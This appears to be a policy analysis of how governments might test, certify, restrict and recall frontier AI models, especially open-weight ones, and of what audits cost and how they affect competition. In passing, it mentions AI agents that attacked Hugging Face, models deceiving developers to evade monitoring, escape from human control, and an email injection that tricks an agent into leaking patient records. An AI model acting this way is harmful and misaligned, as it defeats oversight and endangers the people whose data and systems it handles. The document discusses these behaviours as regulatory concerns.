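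In an emergency, the secretary could issue a provisional order before making the full finding, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. A developer that received the order on 1 June, for example, would have until 11 June to ask for a hearing. If it asked on the last day, the secretary would have to decide by 11 July, and the order would lapse on 16 July unless a final order had replaced it. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time. Until a final order was issued, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds.

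An order could forbid a developer to publish a model's weights but still let it sell access through a filtered service. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

The orders would cover fine-tuned, compressed, pruned and merged copies of a model. This is sensible, since a developer could otherwise avoid an order by making a small change and renaming the model. But the orders would not apply to someone who modified the weights independently, because they bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them.

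If a developer defied an order and left its weights on Hugging Face, the site would arguably be acting together with the developer once it knew about the order. But if the developer obeyed and deleted its files, a hosting site that kept its own copy online might not be acting together with anyone the order binds. The bill also requires the secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so a host might not hear about an order during the first few weeks, when stopping downloads matters most. Congress could fix both problems by letting the secretary name hosting sites and cloud companies in an order and requiring the government to notify them immediately.

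### Europe's power to restrict or recall a model

The EU's equivalent is already law, and the Commission has been able to use it since August 2026. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may ask a developer to meet its legal duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can request that a risk be reduced only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. The clause on restriction and recall covers the harshest measures, but it adds no condition to the general one that a request be necessary and appropriate. Developers have procedural rights, which come from the EU's general rules on enforcing product law, according to a recital in Springlex (2024). These rights normally include a chance to be heard.

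Regulators can still act on a model that is given away. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* notes that making a model available on the market includes supplying it free of charge in the course of a commercial activity. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid service would probably be covered, while a hobbyist might not be.

These requests are backed by fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The fixed sum matters more for a developer that gives its models away, since 3% of a very small turnover would not deter anyone.

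The Commission can act without an imminent catastrophe, and Article 93 sets no 90-day limit on its measures. But unlike the American bill, the article has no rule on modified copies. It is also addressed to providers, and people who only remove a model's refusals usually do not count as providers.

Before making a request, the EU's AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can legally bind the developer to any promises it makes about reducing a systemic risk. For open weights, this may be the most useful part of the article, provided the dialogue starts before publication. A developer might then promise to offer a model only through its own service until it passes a retraining test. The office may not have enough people to do this in time. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and cites a recommendation that the EU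 employ at least 160 people on this work by 2030.

### What a certificate covers after the model changes

A model that passes its test can become dangerous later if people fine-tune it, connect it to new tools or use it for something the testers didn't consider. Its certificate may then give the altered version what Oktenli, in the Washington Examiner, called a "government-approved glow".

A certificate can avoid some of this confusion by listing the file's digital fingerprint. But any change to the file, including the routine compression that lets people run a model on cheaper hardware, changes the fingerprint. A certificate that covered only the original file would therefore exclude many harmless copies. The certifier could also test a few common compressed versions and list their fingerprints.

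A certificate provides almost no information about a fine-tuned copy if the testers examined the model only as published. If they spent $100,000 trying to train dangerous abilities into the model and it stayed below the limit, the result is decent evidence that others with similar money and skill couldn't push it past the limit either. The certificate should therefore state the budget, the methods and the date of the testing.

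A certificate for a model with published weights should expire, perhaps after a year, because the tools and training methods that people use with the model improve. Expiry wouldn't disable any copies, but hosting sites could remove the certified label, and a bank that had promised its insurer to use only certified models would have to wait for a new test or switch models. For a closed model, a regulator can set an expiry date and also require a retest after any substantial change, and the developer can withdraw the model if it fails.

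Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary would have 180 days to write rules defining which modifications are substantial. The rules should require each modified model to be compared with the last version that testers examined in full. Otherwise, a series of small changes could add up to a large one that nobody had examined as a whole, as happened with the 737 MAX.

New uses need a different kind of check. Suppose a hospital connects a certified open-weight model to its email and patient records. The certificate may be good evidence that the model can't help anyone make a virus, but it doesn't show whether a malicious email could trick the hospital's agent into sending out those records. The right way to find out is to test the system in use, as Oktenli proposes and as the EU's conformity assessment does for high-risk uses, though this can't replace a test of the model itself.

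### Reporting incidents

A serious incident can show that a certificate was wrong or is out of date. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it had happened. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours of discovering it.

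Critical incidents include unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model. They also include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but not deception in a test designed to provoke it.

These rules suit closed models better, partly because nobody can steal weights that are already public. Developers of open-weight models also can't see how people use them, so they may never learn about the harm, and they have little commercial reason to look. The bill lets the public report incidents confidentially, and those reports are probably the best source of information about open models. But the under secretary would have to review the developers' reports and could ignore the public's. Congress could also require reports from hosting companies and large business users, since they are more likely to have the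 records.

The under secretary's yearly report to Congress, due from January 2028, would contain only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. That would protect trade secrets but make it hard for other companies to know which faults to look for in their own systems. Air accident investigators publish the cause of a crash so that other airlines can check for it. An AI regulator could likewise send a technical warning to everyone running a related model, and retest the certified versions most likely to share the fault.

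### Models from other countries

MacCarthy thinks the real enforcement problem is developers, customers and data centres outside American jurisdiction. In Just Security, he proposes requiring every model, American or foreign, to pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control before entering the American market. Officials could later withdraw a model if further testing revealed a flaw.

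A Chinese developer might refuse to take part, but a model with open weights can be tested without the developer's help. An American cloud company that wanted to offer Kimi K3 could submit the weights itself, much as a toy importer arranges safety tests for a foreign factory's products. But it could do so only after the weights were published. A failing result could then keep the model out of many American businesses, but it would be too late to keep it off the internet.

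Denying market access would give developers a reason to submit their models earlier. MacCarthy argues that the United States gives up this leverage over China by leaving open models out of its safety reviews. The leverage is probably real over a company that wants American customers for its paid service, but much weaker over a laboratory that only gives its weights away.

China reviews models itself before release, so it can hardly object in principle. But its review covers content, and passing it is no evidence about whether a model can design a virus, so the United States couldn't sensibly accept Chinese approval in place of its own safety tests.

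Countries could accept one another's test measurements and still decide for themselves whether a model passes. Suppose Japan finds that a model completes 17 steps of a simulated attack. Britain could use that figure and fail the model under a limit of 15, while Canada could pass it under a limit of 20. Developers would have to repeat fewer tests, and they would not be tempted to apply first to the most lenient country, because its approval would not be valid everywhere. Britain and the United States have already tested Kimi K3 together. Christoph reports that an international network whose members include the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea is developing shared approaches to testing methods and documentation.

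A country that distrusts another's result for an open-weight model can repeat the test itself if it has the test questions. However, the United States is unlikely to share its classified hacking benchmark with China.

MacCarthy would ideally give the job to a neutral international agency whose assessments every government would respect, and he suggested that the United States use its September talks with China to invite it to help build the agency. He points out that the two countries already cooperate against child pornography networks and online scam centres. Cooperating on hacking is harder, because both governments want to be good at it and neither will want to reveal what its tests can detect. Biological weapons may be a better place to start, since a pandemic would threaten both countries. The agency could begin by running a few agreed tests on models whose developers are about to publish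 the weights, and let each government set its own limits.

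## What testing costs and how it affects competition

Much of the cost of testing and auditing a model is the same whatever the size of its developer. An auditor has to learn how the model works, attack its safeguards and read the records behind its release, whether the model earns $20 million a year or $20 billion.

An audit can take a much larger share of a small developer's revenue than of a large one's, as it does for Alder and Cedar, two of the invented developers in the comparison of coverage rules. Alder took in $20 billion last year by selling access to its closed model. Cedar, a start-up that publishes its weights for free, took in $25 million. Suppose an audit costs $2 million plus 0.01% of revenue, since a bigger company has more to examine. Alder pays $4 million, or 0.02% of its revenue, and Cedar pays just over $2 million, or 8% of its revenue.

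Cedar can afford more than its revenue suggests. It spends about $1 billion a year on AI, mostly its investors' money, so the audit adds about 0.2% to its costs. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can usually afford an audit. The fee is a bigger threat to developers that are subject to the rules but spend little, such as a university or a small firm that modifies someone else's model.

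Delay can cost more than the fee. If a tenth of what Cedar spends during a 30-day review is wasted, it loses about $8 million. The audit also needs staff to answer questions, and ten engineers are a quarter of a company with 40 employees but only 0.25% of one with 4,000.

A standard can also rule out a way of doing business. If Cedar's model fails the test for published weights, Cedar loses the product that its support contracts depend on, even if the test is free. Estimates of audit fees don't include this loss, though it is probably the largest cost for the most capable open-weight models.

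### What AI audits have cost so far

Few figures on the cost of testing have been published, and each covers only part of the work. METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face used about $400,000 of computing credits, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI supplied the credits for free, and METR used them to run a model from the same family as the attacking agents. The figure excludes the investigators' salaries.

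A routine test can be far cheaper. At the prices AISI reported in July, ten simulated attacks with the most expensive model cost about $850 in computing. The main expense is paying people. Having experts spend half an hour marking each of 30,000 answers, as in the earlier example, would cost $2.25 million at an assumed $150 an hour. A regulator would therefore save the most money by using tests that a computer can mark.

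California officials have estimated what the government's side would cost. The state's Government Operations Agency put the cost of a register of AI auditors at $5 million to $10 million a year, according to a California Legislature analysis of AB 1405. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) expected a proposed commission overseeing certain frontier developers to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly paid from fees and penalties. The oversight of accountancy suggests how large such costs could become. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American public companies, had more than 600 staff and an annual budget of $180 million when *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed the law that created it.

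Economy-wide cost estimates run into billions of dollars, but *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls such figures "notoriously unreliable". Its author asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours a new rule would take. This is a quick way to list the tasks involved, but the chatbots' estimates need checking against actual invoices, and hardly any exist for AI audits.

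An estimate can also mislead by leaving costs out. Before American companies began auditing their internal controls in 2004, the SEC, the American securities regulator, estimated that management's own report would cost $91,000 per company. It left out the auditor's fee because it had no basis for estimating it. Consultants later found that companies in the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American firms, had spent an average of $5.9 million in the first year. Critics accused the SEC of a huge error, but Coates and Srinivasan consider this unfair because the two figures measured different things. Anyone who quotes a price for AI audits should say whether it includes computing, the developer's staff time and repairs.

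### Accounting audits and companies that stayed small

Those internal-control audits come from Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that created the accounting board. Managers must report each year on the procedures that protect the company's accounts from error and fraud, and an outside auditor must give an opinion on them. The comparison with AI is fairly close because the law requires companies to buy an outside check and treats small companies differently.

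The SEC let companies delay complying with Section 404 if the shares held by outside investors were worth less than $75 million. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used this limit as a natural experiment, since companies just above and just below it should otherwise be much alike. Coates and Srinivasan report that he found compliance raised audit fees by 86%, or roughly $528,000 for an average company worth about $135 million. Compliance also reduced the market value of small firms on balance, so investors apparently did not think the benefits covered the costs.

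This is good evidence about small companies in the first year, but it overstates the long-run cost because companies and auditors were still learning and the accounting board relaxed its rules in 2007. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) found that, among 96 companies, those that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023 saw a median rise in audit fees of $219,000, or 13%, after which fees generally levelled off. The sample was too small to represent all public companies. The first AI audits will probably also be the most expensive, so a legislature should be wary of judging the scheme by their price.

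The exemption also seems to have discouraged small companies from growing. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008) compared exempt companies with slightly larger ones that had to comply, before and after the rule. The exempt companies began to invest less, pay out more cash to shareholders and reduce the number of shares held by outsiders. The SEC measured each company's size once a year, on the last day of its second financial quarter. In that quarter, the exempt companies also announced more bad news and reported lower earnings. These effects were weaker in companies further below the size limit, which suggests that companies made these changes to avoid the rule.

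A later paper, *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?*, found no fall in investment among small firms that had to comply, relative to others. Both results could be right, since Gao and colleagues looked at companies trying to avoid having to comply. The audit may do little harm to the growth of companies that undergo it, yet still lead others to stay small to avoid it.

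An AI developer could likewise postpone a sale or move a contract into the next year to stay below a revenue threshold. The temptation depends on the audit's price relative to the threshold. At a profit margin of 20%, a developer needs $10 million of extra revenue to pay for a $2 million audit. That is 2% growth at Illinois's threshold of $500 million, so few companies would limit their growth to avoid the audit. The FRONTIER Act's lower threshold of $50 million over three years averages under $17 million a year, so the same $10 million would be growth of about 60%. But the bill covers only developers that have also spent $1 billion on AI, and the investors behind such a company would hardly want it to turn away customers to save $2 million.

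A full outside audit may not be worth its price for small companies. Kinney and Shepardson (2011) found that small firms disclosed many more serious weaknesses in their first outside audits, but their audit fees more than doubled. Small firms that were exempt from the audit and only had to publish management's own report had a similar increase in disclosed weaknesses. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from requiring managers to look for weaknesses and sign a report. Managers of public companies can be sued or prosecuted over a false report, so self-assessment by AI developers would need similar penalties to work as well.

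### Delay for the first developer of a new kind of product

Medical devices provide better evidence on delay. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that the first maker of a new type of high-risk device in the United States spent 34% longer (7.2 months) in approval than the second. She estimated that this delay cost more than 7% of the total expense of bringing such a device to market.

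Regulators' need for time to understand a new technology explained little of the delay that first entrants faced. An earlier version of the work, in Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, covers approvals from 1977 to 2007 and includes implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms. When a redesigned defibrillator received a new product code, its maker faced the delay of a first entrant even though the FDA had understood the technology for years. Approvals for later entrants became faster once the FDA published written guidance with objective criteria for a type of device. Companies short of money were also less likely to be the first to enter.

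An AI developer with an unusual release method, such as publishing weights with a new kind of safeguard, could face the same problem. It would have to help the regulator work out how to test the method, and its competitors could then follow more cheaply. The regulator could pay for the first test of each new method and publish the procedure, which would spread the cost among everyone who benefits.

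*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) compared types of medical device for which the FDA had eased its rules with types for which it had not. It found that looser rules led to more and better new technologies, especially from small and inexperienced firms. This supports the claim that approval costs keep newcomers out, but it does not settle how strict approval should be for AI, because a dangerous model, unlike a faulty device, can harm people who never used it.

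Europe has moved in the opposite direction. Under its newer medical device regulation, the median wait from application to certificate is 19 to 22 months, according to an industry survey in *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*. Much of the wait comes before the technical review begins or after it ends. Participation was voluntary, nobody audited the answers, and some of the figures are inconsistent. Better data should come from January 2028, when every notified body has to publish its median time.

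*Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* reviews the regulation's effect on medical software and describes start-ups that have to pay for the knowledge they need to comply. Fear that makers would withdraw useful devices led the EU to extend its deadlines in 2023, to the end of 2027 or 2028 for most older devices. It is harder to say how many products the rules have removed, because makers have an interest in predicting withdrawals when they lobby for more time, and they drop old products for other reasons too.

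The European experience is still a useful warning about queues. An AI developer that waited 20 months for a certificate would be selling a model several generations old. A regulator should therefore set a deadline for the whole process, including the paperwork before and after the test, and publish how often it meets that deadline.

### When customers drop small suppliers

A rule can increase market concentration without costing small firms anything if it makes customers wary of them. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which outside companies supplied advertising, visitor statistics and other services to more than 27,000 popular websites in 2018, when the EU began enforcing its privacy law, the GDPR. Websites share personal data with these suppliers, so each supplier is a legal risk.

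Within a week, the websites had cut their links to suppliers by 15%. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, particularly Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17%. Three quarters of the drop in links came within two days of the deadline, which makes the law a very likely cause.

By the end of 2018, both figures had returned to their earlier levels, except in advertising, where the market remained 6.3% more concentrated. The longer-term effect is uncertain because the number of suppliers per website had already been growing for years, and regulators fined nobody in this industry until late 2020. Firmer enforcement might have made the change last, or clearer rules might have reassured websites about small suppliers.

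The way fines are set may also have mattered. Websites with few European visitors cut more suppliers than those with many. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the maximum fine depends on a company's worldwide revenue, even if it earns little in Europe. Fines under the EU's AI Act also depend on worldwide revenue, so a developer with few European customers might prefer to leave the EU market.

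After a new safety law, a bank choosing an AI supplier might behave like those websites. It could pick Alder over Cedar because its lawyers have heard of Alder, regardless of which model is safer.

### How a certificate can help an unknown developer

A credible certificate could reassure the same bank about Cedar. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) describes this trade-off for medical devices. Testing makes entering the market slower and more expensive, but it also reduces buyers' uncertainty about quality. An unknown company gains most from that reduced uncertainty, because buyers have little other information about it.

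The clearest measurement comes from eBay, which in 2009 began putting a "top rated" badge on the listings of sellers who met its service standards. In *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2014) studied nearly 23,000 British sellers who had listed identical items at the same price with and without the badge. They compared each seller with itself, so differences in quality between sellers could not explain the result. They also accounted for the better position of badged items in search results.

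The badge raised the chance of a sale by 7%, and buyers would pay about 7% more for a badged item. The badge's effect was 45% greater for sellers with short records of customer feedback (25th percentile) than for those with long ones (75th percentile). It was also about 50% greater in categories where few listings had a badge than in those where many did.

A large company buying an AI model is more careful than someone buying a £14 item on eBay, so the percentages won't apply here, but the reasoning should, particularly to open-weight developers. Without a certificate, each cautious customer has to investigate the model itself. If 50 banks each spend $100,000 checking Cedar's model, they spend $5 million in total, more than twice the price of one audit they could all read. Banks that can't afford to check buy from Alder instead.

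But two things weaken the benefit. Anyone can host Cedar's certified model, so a cloud company might win the bank's business while Cedar paid for the certificate. It would be fairer for hosting companies and large customers to share the cost. A certificate that covers only catastrophic misuse would also leave many of a bank's questions unanswered, such as whether the model invents figures or leaks customers' data, and Cedar might have to buy a separate certificate for those.

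Badges can also keep newcomers out if the criteria include a long record. In *Certification, Reputation and Entry*, Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2018) studied what happened when eBay replaced an easier badge with a stricter one, which required at least 100 sales in the previous year. They compared 400 categories of goods, and the new standard was much harder to meet in some than in others. Where the share of sellers with a badge fell by 10% more, about 3% more new sellers entered over the next three to six months. The new sellers were also better on average, and that improvement lasted longer than the increase in entry.

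Lacking a badge probably became less of a handicap when there were fewer of them. A high standard for AI needn't discourage entry if a new developer can meet it on its first day. Regulators should therefore base the certificate on how the model performs in tests, without requiring years of sales or previous audits.

Elfenbein and colleagues found that when more sellers in a category gained the badge, other sellers lost business, especially those that already had it. A certified AI company would similarly profit from keeping certificates scarce, which is a reason to exclude it from decisions about who gets one.

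### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or its largest members, steers regulation to suit itself. Axios reported in July 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics say this could happen with open-weight models. In their view, rules meant to improve safety could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Closed developers do stand to gain from more scrutiny of open ones.

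The lobbying record fits more than one explanation. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that a fierce technology lobby opposed Illinois's audit law when the state was considering it, but that Anthropic and OpenAI did not take part. New York dropped a similar audit requirement after months of negotiations in which industry had a strong influence. This opposition suggests that companies generally don't expect audits to protect them from competition. But Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading closed developers, can most easily afford audits, so they may have stayed out of the lobby because they expected the law to hold back competitors, or because they thought the risks were serious.

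OpenAI and Anthropic don't always want the same rules either. Anthropic had supported a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests every six months, and in July OpenAI endorsed a weaker one.

Motives are hard to establish, so it is more useful to consider what a closed developer would want if it were trying to exclude rivals: broad coverage, expensive procedures that only a closed developer can carry out (such as monitoring users), and a large say in setting the limit. Amodei's July statement for Anthropic fits that aim poorly, because he spoke favourably of industry proposals to test the most capable models and entirely exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and academia.

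This is a good answer for universities and hobbyists, but they were never much of a threat to Anthropic's business. Its most direct open-weight competitors have very capable models and would still be covered. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) sensibly concludes that it is right to exempt smaller developers based on capability, but that AI laboratories should not set the thresholds alone.

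In its 2024 policy paper, Anthropic also argued that testing bodies outside the large companies make regulatory capture less likely. It warned that industry-led consortia tend to favour approaches with high compliance costs, which suit companies that can spend more. It wanted to keep the set of compulsory tests small, since rules are hard to remove once a government has passed them. Public testers help because they stop competitors from deciding how hard to attack a rival's model, but they don't prevent capture of the process for setting the limit, which offers most of the commercial advantage.

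Capture can also benefit a company's competitors. In her dissertation, Stern examined votes at 110 meetings of the FDA's outside advisers. Advisers with a financial conflict of interest were 18% more likely to vote for a new medical device, mostly because they favoured products made by competitors of the companies they had ties to. She suggests they were trying to make later approval easier for those companies. An expert with ties to an AI company might likewise be too lenient with the first rival to release a dangerous kind of model, if the company planned to release one next.

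Losing competitors could reduce safety too. The industry letter of July 2026, which Willison quotes, argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. If three companies supplied every hospital and bank, a flaw in one model could affect a third of them at once. Nobody knows how many developers a testing regime would drive out, but a regulator should count their loss as a drawback of testing.

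Oktenli argues in the Washington Examiner that China would gain if testing made American open models slower and more expensive to release. He is right if the rule covers only American developers. But if American cloud companies and large businesses could use only tested models, Moonshot's models would need the same test to reach those customers, and Moonshot would keep its advantage only among users the law can't reach.

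### Making testing cheaper for small developers

Size thresholds are the usual way to spare small developers the cost of testing, but the accounting evidence suggests using them with care. Exempting a small developer from the test would leave its model unexamined, so a legislature could subsidize the fee instead. The public could pay the whole fee for developers with less than $50 million in revenue and a declining share for those with up to $500 million. A developer would then lose support gradually as its revenue grew, rather than facing a $2 million bill all at once.

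Small developers could also have lighter paperwork. Given what Kinney and Shepardson found, a report signed by the company's managers might replace the outside audit of its procedures, with random checks and penalties for lying. However, dropping the audit could lead to weaker controls. GAO looked at 100 companies that had to correct their published accounts in 2022 and 2023. Among those exempt from the outside audit, 73% admitted both ineffective controls and serious weaknesses in them, compared with 59% of the others. Small companies tend to have weaker controls anyway, so the exemption may not be the cause, but the difference is still a good reason to have outsiders test the model itself.

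**Public money.** A government that offers free tests has to prevent developers from using them to find bugs. It could give each model one free test and one free retest, then charge for more. Public funding also makes testers less dependent on gifts like OpenAI's credits to METR, which a small developer couldn't match. Testers need such gifts less for open-weight models, because they can run those models on rented chips. At the $72 an hour assumed earlier, $400,000 would pay for running Kimi K3 nonstop for more than seven months.

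If 100 start-ups each adapt the same open-weight model and each need a $2 million examination, they spend $200 million in total. If they can rely on one examination of the original and pay $20,000 each for a quick screen of their changes, the total is $4 million, or $14 million if five fail the screen and need a full examination. In this case, publishing the weights makes compliance cheaper because many small companies share one well-tested model. The start-ups can share the examination only if the original developer or the regulator publishes enough of the results for them to compare their versions with the original.

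**Recognition across borders.** If five countries each required their own $2 million test, the tests would cost Cedar 40% of its yearly revenue and Alder 0.05%. Cedar would probably stay out of the smaller countries. Anthropic proposed mutual recognition agreements in 2024, and small developers would gain the most from them. Even if the countries shared only their measurements and kept their own limits, Cedar would pay for one test instead of five.

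None of these remedies helps a developer whose model is too dangerous to publish. The regulator can reduce the developer's cost of finding this out. It could also help the developer offer the model through a monitored service instead, for example by lending the developer computers for the first few months.

### Too few auditors

Auditors also have fixed costs. An independent verification organisation needs secure rooms, powerful computers, insurance and rare specialists before it can take its first client. Suppose this costs $20 million a year and there are six very large developers. Each developer has to pay at least $3.3 million towards the fixed cost if they all share one auditor, but $20 million if each has its own. The market will therefore tend towards a few large auditors unless somebody else pays for the equipment.

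Accountancy shows how a shortage of testers can limit choice and raise fees. Four firms audit nearly all of the largest American companies, and because of conflict-of-interest rules, a company that already uses two of them as consultants may have only two left to choose from. When Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act took effect, auditors were in short supply. Small companies had to compete with large ones for them, and the fees small companies paid rose sharply, as Gao and colleagues describe.

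A shortage of auditors would hurt open-weight developers in particular. An auditor with room for one more client would prefer Alder, which will come back every six months, to Cedar, which needs one examination before it publishes. Alder can keep selling its current model while it waits for its next audit, but if the law requires approval before publication, Cedar can't release its new model until an auditor examines it.

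Relying on very few auditors also means that a gap in one auditor's tests affects many models. If one firm examines every frontier model and has no good test for whether a model could help someone attack a water system, no frontier model will be properly tested for that risk.

California may be the first place to show how many auditors will enter the market. The Next Web reports that California's legislature has passed a version of SB 813 that requires the state to certify verification organisations by January 2028. A state or federal government could support more auditors by letting qualified ones share a public laboratory. If that cut each auditor's fixed cost to $5 million, an audit from one of six auditors would cost each client $5 million, though taxpayers or a levy would have to fund the laboratory. The government could also require each auditor to reserve some of its time for small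 developers.
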